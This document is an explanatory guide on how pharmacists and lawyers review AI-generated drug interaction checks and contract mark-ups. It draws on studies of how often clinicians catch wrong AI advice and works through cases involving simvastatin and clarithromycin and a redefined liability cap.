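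4. **Check severity, dose, kidney function and timing.** A pair can be harmless at one dose and dangerous at another, and a kidney result can change the answer. It can also mislead. The NHS model wanted to halve one man's apixaban because of a raised creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, but the guidelines also require advanced age or low body weight. Timing covers whether the patient will really take the two drugs during the same days. In another NHS case, the model raised an alarm about simvastatin although a note on the prescription had told the patient to stop it during an antibiotic course.

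5. **Judge the recommended action.** The action has to remove the risk without creating a worse one. The NHS model advised a 76-year-old woman to stop amitriptyline immediately, when she needed to reduce it gradually. It is worth checking the whole medication list again as it would stand after the change.

6. **Record the reason for accepting or rejecting each item.** "Not significant at this dose, checked against the label" is useful to the next pharmacist, while "overridden" is not. The pharmacist should also record anything the model missed, because nothing else will. Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, recommend an audit trail that includes the model version, the prompts and the overrides.

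Zitu and colleagues also recommend that each alert to a clinician include brief supporting evidence, a confidence rating and a next action. The evidence speeds up the third step but doesn't help with the second.

### Simvastatin, amlodipine and clarithromycin

Suppose a 68-year-old man takes 40 mg of simvastatin a day for cholesterol and amlodipine for blood pressure. His doctor prescribes a week of clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a chest infection. The AI draft's only warning is that his simvastatin dose should come down, because it should not exceed 20 mg a day with amlodipine.

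The warning is correct. The FDA's *ZOCOR® (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the August 2023 revision of the US label, sets that limit. But it also contraindicates simvastatin with clarithromycin and other strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. Clarithromycin raises the amount of simvastatin in the body and with it the risk of muscle damage. Severe muscle damage, called rhabdomyolysis, can injure the kidneys and in rare cases kill. The contraindication applies at every dose, so a cut to 20 mg would not make the combination acceptable.

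A model could miss the pair because of where the label mentions it. The contraindications section refers only to "macrolide antibiotics", the class that includes clarithromycin, and the drug's name appears later, in a table of interactions. A search for the patient's drugs by name could return the dosing section, which names amlodipine, and leave out the contraindications. The same search might have worked on an older FDA copy of the label, from 2019, which named clarithromycin in its opening summary, beside the amlodipine limit.

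The clarithromycin label is plainer. The FDA's 2018 copy for the brand Biaxin lists simvastatin by name among the contraindications. A later clarithromycin label, reproduced by the commercial site PrescriberPoint, gives the risk of muscle damage as the reason. The label of a newly started drug is therefore a good place to begin.

| Step | What the pharmacist finds | Does it catch the missed pair? |
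|---|---|---|
| Confirm the medication list | All three drugs are on it | No |
| Look before reading the model's list | Clarithromycin is contraindicated with simvastatin | Yes |
| Look up the reported pair | The 20 mg limit with amlodipine is real | Not in a two-drug look-up, though reading the full simvastatin label would |
| Check severity, dose, kidneys and timing | 40 mg is over the limit, so the warning applies | No |
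| Judge the recommended action | A cut to 20 mg is right for amlodipine | Only if the pharmacist rechecks the whole list after the change |
| Record the reason | The warning was correct | No |

Looking for interactions before reading the AI's analysis is the only step that reliably catches one the AI missed, and it is probably the easiest to skip. A pharmacist who skips it can verify the AI's warning, phone the doctor, get the dose halved and believe the check has worked, while the patient goes home with two drugs he should not take together.

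Kidney function also affects the dose, though checking it would not reveal the missing pair. The label recommends a starting dose of 5 mg for patients with severe kidney impairment, so the model's 20 mg ceiling would not be enough to determine their dose.

Once the pharmacist has found the contraindicated pair, the obvious step is to ask the doctor for an antibiotic that does not interact with simvastatin. If the man has to have clarithromycin, the label's instruction is to suspend simvastatin for the whole course. He then needs to know when to stop simvastatin, when to restart it, and at what dose, because the 20 mg limit with amlodipine will still apply. The pharmacist also needs to look up the third pair, clarithromycin with amlodipine, because suspending simvastatin does not affect it. The record should show that the pharmacist accepted the amlodipine warning and that the draft omitted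 a contraindicated pair.

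## How often pharmacists and other clinicians catch wrong AI advice

A direct test of the simvastatin case would give a few hundred pharmacists an AI interaction list with one dangerous pair missing and count how many noticed the omission. The three main studies of pharmacists working with AI tested other things. One paired an image classifier with the visual check of a filled bottle. The other two used language models to review prescriptions, but one sample contained no significant interactions, and the other study's results don't show which of the model's mistakes the pharmacists accepted. Experiments on doctors and medical students provide some of the missing evidence, and most of their results are less encouraging.

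### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections at the final check

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 licensed US pharmacists, run from January to May 2023. Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of pills in a filled bottle with reference images of the right drug, and accepted or rejected each fill. They did one block of 100 checks alone and another with advice from an AI classifier, in random order. Half of the pharmacists saw only ticks or crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of how certain the classifier was.

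In earlier testing the classifier was right 98.46% of the time, so each pharmacist would have had only one or two errors to catch in 100 recommendations. The researchers therefore chose enough images it had misclassified to make 18 of the 100 recommendations wrong. Sixteen of those were to reject a correct fill, and two were to approve a wrong drug. The table shows the share of decisions that were correct.

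| Classifier's advice | Decisions in each AI group | Plain advice | With histogram | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a wrong drug | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Rejects a correct drug | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| Rejects a wrong drug | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Approves a correct drug | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Approving a wrong drug is the mistake that can hurt a patient, but the trial measured it least precisely because only two images tested it. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 76.7% is 23 correct decisions out of 30 and 83.3% is 25 out of 30. The displays differ by two decisions, and the unaided rate falls between them. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram "acted as a safeguard" against bad approvals, but 60 decisions are too few to establish that. The margin of error is wide enough that plain advice could be harmless or considerably worse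 than no advice.

The figures for wrong rejections are firmer. Working alone, the pharmacists rejected about 5% of correct fills. When the classifier told them to reject a correct fill, they did so 19% of the time with plain advice and 14% with the histogram. In a pharmacy, this would usually mean a needless recheck, which takes time but rarely harms anyone. Some of the increase may come from the images. The pharmacists saw different images when working alone, and the ones the classifier got wrong may have been hard for people too.

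The pharmacists were probably more alert than they would be at work. Almost a quarter of the fills in the trial were wrong, while Lester and colleagues cite an estimate that dispensing errors occur in 1.5% of prescriptions. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the same experiment, reports that immediately after every decision, the screen told the pharmacists whether they were right and whether the bottle held the correct drug. At work, they may not learn of a mistake until weeks later, if at all.

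Kim and colleagues also report that the histogram showed high certainty on the images behind the bad approvals, which makes it harder to see how it could have helped with them. It showed spread-out bars, indicating uncertainty, on 16 of the 22 wrong drugs that the classifier correctly rejected. One pharmacist told them, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down". That habit is sensible, but it does not protect against errors when the plot stays green.

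Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious in general. This fits with the histogram group accepting fewer of the correct fills that the classifier had approved (94.1%, against 99.2% with plain advice). But more cautious pharmacists should also have agreed with more of the wrong rejections, and the histogram group agreed with fewer. The groups were small, and the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, so the difference may have little to do with the display.

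The researchers also tracked the pharmacists' eyes by webcam. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports that between 19% and 26% of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) moved to the classifier's part of the screen. Pharmacists looked at the classifier's ticks and crosses first in about 42% of the aided checks. They still looked at the filled bottle about as often as they did without its help.

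When the advice was wrong, the median time pharmacists spent on the photograph of the filled bottle rose from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds. The extra time may not mean they suspected an error, because 16 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice were rejections, and a red cross prompts a second look more than four green ticks do. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people accepted bad advice after viewing everything they needed to refute it. The pill researchers registered their trial only retrospectively, so readers cannot check whether they changed their outcome measures before then.

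Plain advice saved no time compared with working alone. The histogram group was faster than the plain-advice group in every situation, and faster than unaided pharmacists in all except wrong rejections of correct fills. Those decisions took an average of 7.6 seconds with the histogram and 9.3 with plain advice. The histogram group does not seem to have saved time by skipping the pills, because it spent slightly longer looking at them (a median of 0.92 seconds, against 0.80).

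### Language models and prescription review

Liu and colleagues' two junior pharmacists did much better with a language model than without one. Sensitivity, the share of real problems that they found, rose from 55% to 98%, or all but one of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions. The model had flagged that one too, but the pharmacist overrode the warning. They found more of every kind of problem in the sample:

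- Drugs that did not match the diagnosis: 31 of 51 alone, 50 with the model.
- Wrong doses: 5 of 11 alone, all 11 with the model.
- Duplicated treatments: 1 of 5 alone, all 5 with the model.

Average review time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, and review was faster for all 213 prescriptions. The timing excluded the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed for each prescription, because the researchers had run it beforehand. Some of the time saved may also have come from pharmacists checking less.

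By the original answer key, the pharmacists caught 10 of 15 false alarms (67%), but three of the five they accepted may have been real problems. After the experiment, Liu and colleagues asked their expert panel to look again at prescriptions that the panel had passed but someone in the experiment had flagged. The panel changed its verdict on three, all of which the pharmacists working with the model had flagged. With those three removed, the pharmacists caught 10 of 12 false alarms (83%). The panel knew about the flags the second time, which may have swayed it.

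Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the model's fabrications the pharmacists spotted. Without the package inserts, the model's output included 19 pieces of wrong dosing advice and seven false indications (wrong statements about what a drug is for), as well as the invented interactions. Supplying the insert text removed the fabrications from 33 of the 42 affected prescriptions, left nine with a fabrication and introduced one in a prescription that had none before. The pharmacists worked with the insert-based output, which contained 10 fabrications.

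With no significant interaction in the sample and no misses by the model, the study also leaves interaction checking and omission errors untested.

The sample also made the alerts look unusually reliable. Experts judged 29% of the prescriptions inappropriate, and about 80% of the model's alerts were true. Liu and colleagues calculate that only about 35% of its alerts would be true if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate. Pharmacists who dismiss most false alarms when 80% of alerts are true may become less careful, or more dismissive, when about two-thirds are false. A senior pharmacist would probably also gain less from the model than these two juniors did, because a senior would miss fewer problems without it.

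Ong and colleagues used much harder material and more pharmacists, though still only six, four of them junior. Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight invented hospital patients in 90 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, and a different set without them. The researchers planted 91 errors across the 40 cases, adapted from their institution's records of pharmacists' interventions and reported errors. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with the model. The researchers report a 1.5-fold improvement for errors that could cause serious harm.

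These differences are large, but with so few pharmacists they could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together gave a p-value of 0.38, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 38% of the time if the three arms were equal.

Pharmacists identified 43% of dosage errors with the model and 52% without it. Ong and colleagues note that dosing rules vary between regions and hospitals, and that the model's broad training data was not restricted to carefully selected medication content or the latest dosing guidelines. Some pharmacists may have known the local rule but deferred to a model note that didn't reflect it. That would be automation bias, but the paper doesn't separate results by whether the model's note was right, so it doesn't show how often pharmacists caught wrong advice. The drop could also be due to chance,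 as could the overall gain.

When these pharmacists worked with the model, 57% of the problems they reported were real, compared with 35% for the model alone and 52% for the pharmacists alone. This is some evidence that they discarded many of the model's false alarms, though the 90-minute sessions gave them more time to do so than a busy ward would.

### Doctors who receive wrong drafts and wrong advice

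The closest study to draft-and-approve is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct each one. The catch rate for each error was therefore 25% to 35%.

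Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it, and roughly four to eight others edited it but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as evidence of careful review would count that second group as careful reviewers. Of the 20 doctors, 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. The study is small and has no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, who also make errors.

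Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) compared doctors who received erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify*. Doctors could choose whether to consult it. According to the newsletter writer Patel, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often.

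Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them reflects the difference between good and flawed advice. Some gap would appear even among sensible doctors, because good advice helps. Patel presents the gap as harm from exposure to AI, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, and the AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of them. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

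The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a willingness to go along with any plausible second opinion, and a pharmacist who checks a colleague's draft may have the same difficulty.

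These catch rates are mostly far below those for the pills. One reason may be that a pharmacist who doubts the classifier has both photographs on the screen, while a doctor who doubts a drafted reply may have to search the patient's chart. If the draft leaves something out, nothing in it will prompt the doctor to search. This doesn't explain the mammogram results, since the radiologists had the image in front of them, although rating a suspicious shadow takes more judgement than reading the imprint on a tablet.

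A pharmacist looking for a drug interaction that the AI left out is in roughly the same position as a doctor checking a drafted reply. Biro and colleagues' catch rate of 25% to 35% is therefore probably a better guide for that task than the 77% to 83% for wrong pills, even though it comes from only four errors in a simulation.

### How accuracy can rise while errors go uncaught

Many of these reviewers did better overall with AI, even though they often accepted its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found both effects. In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the answer, then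 kept or changed their own choice.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and spoiled 23 of their right ones. The published counts also make it possible to work out how they did when the model was right and when it was wrong:

| Model's answer | Decisions | Physician correct before seeing it | Physician correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
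| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Accuracy rose because the model was right seven times out of eight. When it was wrong, the physicians did worse than they had on their own and caught the error 34% of the time. Chanda and colleagues report a higher rate, 65%, because they count only the 48 decisions in which the physician had started with the right answer. In the other 44, the physician and the model were both wrong at the start, and none of the final answers were right.

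The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = model accuracy × reviewer's accuracy when the model is right + model error rate × catch rate

Overall accuracy here is 0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.34, or about 83%. The second term, which covers cases where the model was wrong, contributes only 0.04, so its loss would be easy to miss in the overall figure. If a better model were right 98% of the time and the physicians caught none of its errors, overall accuracy would still rise to about 88%. Patients as a group would be better off, but the physician's approval would not protect them from the model's remaining errors.

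Telling reviewers to trust the model less would also introduce errors. The physicians gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where the model was right, and corrected the model in only 31. They would have scored 87.5% by copying the model every time, which is higher than they scored when using it.

Other diagnostic trials have had similar results. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. The paper also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with a language model outperformed doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, though results varied widely between studies. Liu and colleagues' findings are more hopeful, because pharmacists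 made fewer mistakes with the model than it made alone, but all the errors they had to catch were false alarms.

The physicians in the dermatology study relied heavily on the citations. When the model contradicted a right answer, physicians kept that answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no cited passage supported the model, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, and Chanda and colleagues think such passages made wrong answers look well founded.

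The numbers are small, and the causation could be reversed. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously.

The study's conditions made wrong advice easier to catch than in daily practice in some ways and harder in others. The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which a pharmacist with a queue may not do, and they had to consider every citation. But the researchers had told them not to look anything up. The model, Llama-4 Scout, is well behind the current best, and a stronger model would make fewer errors and perhaps more convincing ones. The study had no group that only reconsidered its answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having a second try.

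The same arithmetic applies to omission errors. In Lyell and colleagues' older experiment, medical students overlooked the planted prescribing error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with a correct alert, and 77.8% when the alert for that error failed to appear. If alerts worked for 90% of errors, the students would overlook about 15% of errors (0.9 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 77.8%), less than a third of the rate without alerts. Alerts would reduce the total overlooked as long as they worked for more than about 41% of errors.

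But the students caught only 22% of the errors for which no alert appeared, compared with 51% when they worked without an alert system. The calculation assumes that they would behave the same way however reliable the alerts were, but they might well become less careful as the alerts improved.

The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference, which each alert linked to directly. Neither interruptions nor longer medication lists significantly changed the bias. The students' average age was 24 and few had any training in electronic prescribing, so practising prescribers might do better. But the result suggests that telling people to verify everything is a weak safeguard.

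The pill experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale. Pharmacists made 94.2% of decisions correctly with plain advice, 93.1% with the histogram and 91.3% unaided, but plain advice had the worst results on both kinds of wrong advice. It still had the highest overall score because pharmacists accepted almost every correct fill that the classifier approved, and those fills made up 60 of the 100 trials. This happened even though the classifier gave wrong advice in 18 of the trials. At its usual error rate of under 2%, a poor catch rate would barely affect the overall score.

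The choice of denominator can also make the risk look small in a large trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 lung pathology readings with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. That is 0.2% of all the AI-assisted readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Ten per cent is still a good result compared with the other experiments, but a hospital or pharmacy that sees only the 0.2% figure cannot make that comparison.

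## Where to place the lawyer's check in contract review, and how to do it

The lawyer checks the other side's draft after the model has compared it with the playbook and marked it up, and before negotiation and signature. How well this check works depends on the other stages. If a schedule is missing from the file, neither the model nor the lawyer can check it. If the model applied the organisation's selling playbook to a purchase, its edits help the other side. Negotiation adds text after the lawyer's review, so the signed version may contain clauses that no lawyer has read.

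Many legal departments already use a model somewhere in this sequence. In a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and Relativity, cited in Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026), 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier.

### How much of the contract the lawyer reads

The options resemble the pharmacist's, but contracts are long, so two organisations that both "review every contract" may do very different amounts of reading.

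| What the lawyer reads | Model errors that no one sees before signature |
|---|---|
| The whole of every contract | Only those that depend on something outside the file, such as a missing schedule or terms on a web page |
| Only the clauses the model flagged | Misses in unflagged clauses, and missing clauses that the model did not notice |
| Only contracts above a value or risk threshold | Every kind of error in the contracts below it |
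| A sample of finished contracts | Every kind of error, since the lawyer reads even the sampled contracts too late |

The first row assumes a careful reader. It describes what the lawyer has the chance to see.

In Anthropic's legal department, a lawyer reviews every contract marked up by the company's model, Claude, before it goes any further. According to Anthropic's May 2026 guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, Claude compares versions of a document, highlights the changes and recommends wording from the company's commercial playbook. It can also suggest edits in the margin, where a reviewer can ask it whether a phrase meets the company's standard. Anthropic reports that this process has cut the work from hours to minutes per agreement, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the guide gives no error count.

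Some law firms sell the same arrangement. Crosby, a New York firm, uses software agents and lawyers to review and negotiate commercial contracts, according to Stanford CodeX's *Crosby* entry. The investment-research site Sacra reports that the software compares each clause with a library of market-standard terms and drafts the edits. A licensed attorney then reviews the output, adjusts it for unusual cases and signs off. The client typically gets an answer within an hour.

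Kyra Law is a British start-up that is not currently regulated and works mainly for young companies. In *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026), its co-founder Joey Irwin says that nothing leaves the firm except through a qualified solicitor, and that the AI's accuracy "varies a lot by the type of work". He also describes a funding round for which other firms wanted £30,000 and eight weeks, while Kyra quoted £10,000 and could finish by the end of the month.

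None of these accounts specifies whether the lawyer reads the whole contract or only the model's edits, and a lawyer could sign off on every document either way. Commercial pressure probably favours reading only the edits, since Bain Capital Ventures' *Crosby Is Building the Agentic Law Firm of the Future* describes a long-term goal of bringing the lawyer's minutes per page as close to zero as possible. A firm could move from reading whole contracts to reading only flagged clauses without anyone deciding to.

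### Letting the model sort the contracts

Anthropic also publishes instructions that make Claude sort incoming non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which companies promise to keep each other's information confidential. Anthropic's *NDA Review* has three grades:

- Green means that the agreement satisfies every position in the playbook and can go to signature.
- Yellow means that a term deviates from the playbook, or that the playbook does not cover it. A lawyer looks at the flagged items, and the agreement goes to signature if they are acceptable.
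- Red means that the agreement hits something on the "never accept" list, or has a structure the organisation does not use. It stops until the legal team has dealt with it.

Yellow is therefore a flagged-clauses check, and green is a risk threshold below which nobody on the legal team has to read anything. The instructions call green "the only path to signature without lawyer review". They include some sensible restrictions. Claude may issue a green only if a lawyer has reviewed the playbook positions behind it. An agreement that contains obligations beyond confidentiality, such as exclusivity or a promise not to hire the other side's staff, gets at least a yellow. Before an agreement can proceed, a user who is not a lawyer has to confirm that they have gone over it with one, though nothing verifies the answer.

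The weakness is the same as in pharmacy screening. If the model overlooks a promise not to hire the other side's staff, the agreement can get a green rating and no lawyer sees it. The rule about extra obligations doesn't prevent this, because it works only if the model finds them.

A threshold that doesn't rely on the model's reading is safer in this respect. A purchasing system already records the price and the type of contract, and an ordinary word search can find "exclusive" or "indemnify", but not an unusual wording of the same idea. Price alone is a poor guide, because an NDA usually has no price and can still restrict who a company hires or does business with.

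An organisation can also configure the instructions so that every result ends by asking the user to send the agreement to the legal team for confirmation. The *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, the package that contains the NDA instructions, describes every output as a draft for attorney review, which does not fit well with the green route. Two companies with the same software could therefore have a lawyer confirming every NDA or almost none. Anyone judging the check needs to see the settings as well as the product description.

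Sampling can measure what a threshold lets through, but it takes more reading than people might expect. For example, if 600 NDAs a year are rated green and 12 of them contain a serious problem that the model missed, a lawyer who reads a random 5%, or 30 agreements, has a 54% chance of drawing none of the 12 (0.95 to the power of 12). The lawyer would then report no missed problems, even after reading every sampled agreement perfectly.

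### Garfield.Law's plan to move to sampling

Garfield.Law is the best-documented case of a law firm that planned to move from checking all of its AI's output to checking only some of it. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. It pursues unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court and does not review contracts, so it is a model here only for how to staff the check.

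Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes a system that takes an unpaid invoice uploaded by a user and drafts reminders, a formal letter, the claim and eventually the trial papers. The firm's co-founder Philip Young, an experienced litigator, said he was watching all the documents the system generated during a staggered launch. He planned to adopt a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. The SRA also described closer oversight during the launch, and said the system needs the client's approval before each step and cannot propose case law.

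The firm does not seem to have moved to sampling by August 2026. In April, Young told the International Bar Association that a lawyer still checked documents written with a language model before the firm issued them (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). In August, China Newsweek's *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026) reported that Young personally reviewed every document the system generated, sometimes in a few seconds. The magazine describes Young as the firm's only lawyer, although Legal Futures counted four solicitors and a barrister on the team at launch.

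Robbie (2026) contradicts Young's description, reporting in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work for Garfield's client Tamires Camal Taquidir, who won a trial in May 2026. Young's description, which he gave to two publications, is probably better evidence of the firm's routine, but he founded the company he is describing.

Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change anything and that the human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right about this kind of work, because fixed rules control Garfield's procedure and deadlines, the language model mostly extracts facts from documents, and a reviewer who edits correct drafts can add errors.

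A low correction rate is weak evidence that errors are rare. A reviewer who corrects 0.5% of drafts could be catching every error when one draft in 200 is wrong, or only a tenth of the errors when one in 20 is wrong.

Dominic Li, the outside lawyer who represented Taquidir in court, told China Newsweek that Garfield's file was professional and its witness statement thorough, but that it had miscalculated the interest on the debt. Li emailed to have it corrected. If Young had reviewed that document like the others, he missed the mistake, and Li found it while preparing for trial. Few of Garfield's other documents have had that kind of reading. Of roughly 700 claims, China Newsweek reports, opponents had contested about 1%, and only Taquidir's had gone to trial.

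In Garfield's process, the client checks the facts and the firm checks the law, so each approves what they know. This division would also work well for contracts, because the manager who agreed the deal is often better placed than the lawyer to notice a wrong price or delivery date in a schedule.

A second AI-based firm, LawFairy, uses a form of flagged-only review. The SRA authorised it in February 2026 to handle immigration matters. Its system applies fixed rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags cases that call for judgement for a person to review. Sönke Lund, who chairs a bar association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system may not recognise when a person's circumstances fall under an exception that its rules do not cover. The system would then also fail to flag the case.

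### Errors to look for in the mark-up

A missing clause is easy to overlook because there is no text to highlight. NDAs typically have five exceptions to the duty of confidentiality: information that is public, that the recipient already had, that it developed independently, that it received from someone else without restriction, or that the law requires it to disclose. If the last exception is missing, the recipient could have to choose between breaking the contract and disobeying a court, even though every sentence in the NDA might comply with the playbook.

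Changed definitions are harder to notice. A change to one definition alters the meaning of every clause that uses the defined term. A model that compares clauses with the playbook one at a time can pass all of those clauses because their wording is the same.

Cross-references can break when the model edits a contract. If it inserts a new clause 9, the old clause 15 becomes clause 16. A sentence beginning "subject to clause 15" may now refer to the rules on sending notices instead of an important exception to the liability limit. Word processors can update references set up as automatic fields, but not numbers typed by hand.

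Models can also misapply a correct playbook rule. The most common mistake may be applying it for the wrong side, since a seller wants a low limit on its liability and the buyer wants a high one. Anthropic's NDA instructions require the model to establish which side the company is on, and record it in the output, before applying any rule. A model can also overlook fallback terms. In the earlier supply contract, the playbook preferred 60 days to pay but allowed 30, so a model that objected to a 30-day term would waste a round of negotiation.

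A wrong summary can do more damage than a wrong edit, because a busy manager may read only the summary. A model might write that either party can end the contract on 30 days' notice when only the supplier can. For a clean NDA, Anthropic's instructions limit the executive summary to two short sentences, stating that there are no red flags and that the agreement should go for signature. A table of the checks goes underneath, where a hurried reader can skip it.

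The NDA instructions tell the model to make the smallest possible change, editing a word rather than a phrase and a phrase rather than a sentence, because replacing a whole clause discards good drafting and forces the other side to reread everything. Small edits also give the lawyer less new text to check. If a problem needs new drafting, the model must send the section to the legal team instead of attempting it. Similarly, rules stop Amazon's pharmacy system from offering a suggestion for a difficult prescription.

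### What the benchmarks measure

Independent accuracy figures for contract work are old by the standards of these models, and they favor AI in drafting and lawyers in redlining, which means marking up a contract. In September 2025 the research group Legal Benchmarks found that lawyers' first drafts of contract language were reliable 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that lawyers scored 79.7% at redlining and beat the AI products in the test.

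Drafting a clause on request and finding what is wrong with someone else's contract are different jobs, which may explain some of the contrast. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with much stronger models, so lawyers may well have lost the lead they had in redlining in early 2025. Neither score measures how often a tool passes a contract that contains a bad definition. A buyer who wants to know that would have to test the tool on such contracts.

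Vendors' measures are even less suited to that question. In its guide, Anthropic suggests judging a pilot by the time saved and by how often a lawyer keeps Claude's draft without a meaningful rewrite. Both figures improve when the model gets better, but also when the lawyers read less.

### The lawyer's steps

The following order is built around these errors, and a team could reasonably adapt it to its own contracts.

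1. **Check the file.** The lawyer confirms that it is the latest version, that every schedule is there and that someone has obtained any outside terms it refers to. If there has been an earlier round, the lawyer runs a fresh comparison with the last version their side sent, because the other side may not have tracked all of its changes. The lawyer also confirms which playbook the model used, and for which side.

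2. **Read the definitions and the most expensive clauses before opening the model's comments.** These usually include price, liability, indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses), length and termination. A short note of each position gives the lawyer something to compare with the AI draft.

3. **Trace the defined terms and cross-references in those clauses.** For each capitalised word, the lawyer finds its definition, and for each clause number, the clause. Where a clause produces a sum of money, the lawyer works it out with the real figures.

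4. **Go through the playbook and find each required term in the contract.** Working in this direction exposes missing clauses. Starting from the contract does not, because a reader can only compare what is there.

5. **Review the model's edits.** Each one needs a reason in the actual playbook, which the lawyer should open instead of relying on the model's paraphrase. The lawyer also looks up any legal authority cited in a comment. Asking the model in the margin whether its own wording meets the standard is quick, but it is not an independent check.

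6. **Read the unmarked pages, including the schedules.** In the supply contract, the supplier's right to raise prices on 14 days' notice was in a technical schedule at the back.

7. **Compare the summary with the clauses.** Anyone who will sign on the strength of the summary needs a version that a lawyer has corrected.

8. **Check again before signature.** The lawyer compares the final version with the last one they approved, reads whatever changed and retests the cross-references. The record should include any problems that the model missed.

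The third and fourth steps differ most from proofreading a mark-up, because in them the lawyer checks parts of the contract that the model may not have marked.

### A liability cap with a changed definition

Suppose the same manufacturer is buying software to run its warehouse. It will pay £388,000 a year for the subscription and £12,000 for support, or £400,000 in total. Its playbook requires the supplier to accept liability of at least 150% of the annual "Charges". The liability clause on page 19 of the supplier's draft limits each year's liability to 100% of the Charges payable in that year.

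The model changes 100% to 150% and adds a comment citing the playbook. A lawyer who reads the marked-up clause will find that the edit is correct, the wording is standard and the result matches the rule. The edit seems to have raised the supplier's maximum liability from £400,000 to £600,000.

On page 2, however, the supplier has defined "Charges" as the support charges in Part B of Schedule 3. It calls the price of the subscription "Subscription Fees".

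| Liability limit | If Charges means everything the manufacturer pays | As the contract defines Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's draft, 100% | £400,000 | £12,000 |
| After the model's edit, 150% | £600,000 | £18,000 |

If the software fails and the manufacturer loses £500,000 that it could otherwise recover, the contract limits what it can recover to £18,000. The edit the lawyer approved added £6,000 a year in protection.

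Nothing on page 19 would reveal this. The definition on page 2 also looks harmless by itself, since contracts often define several kinds of payment. A lawyer who reads all the pages in order could easily forget the definition before reaching the cap. The third step exposes the problem because the lawyer has to look up "Charges" and work out the limit in pounds.

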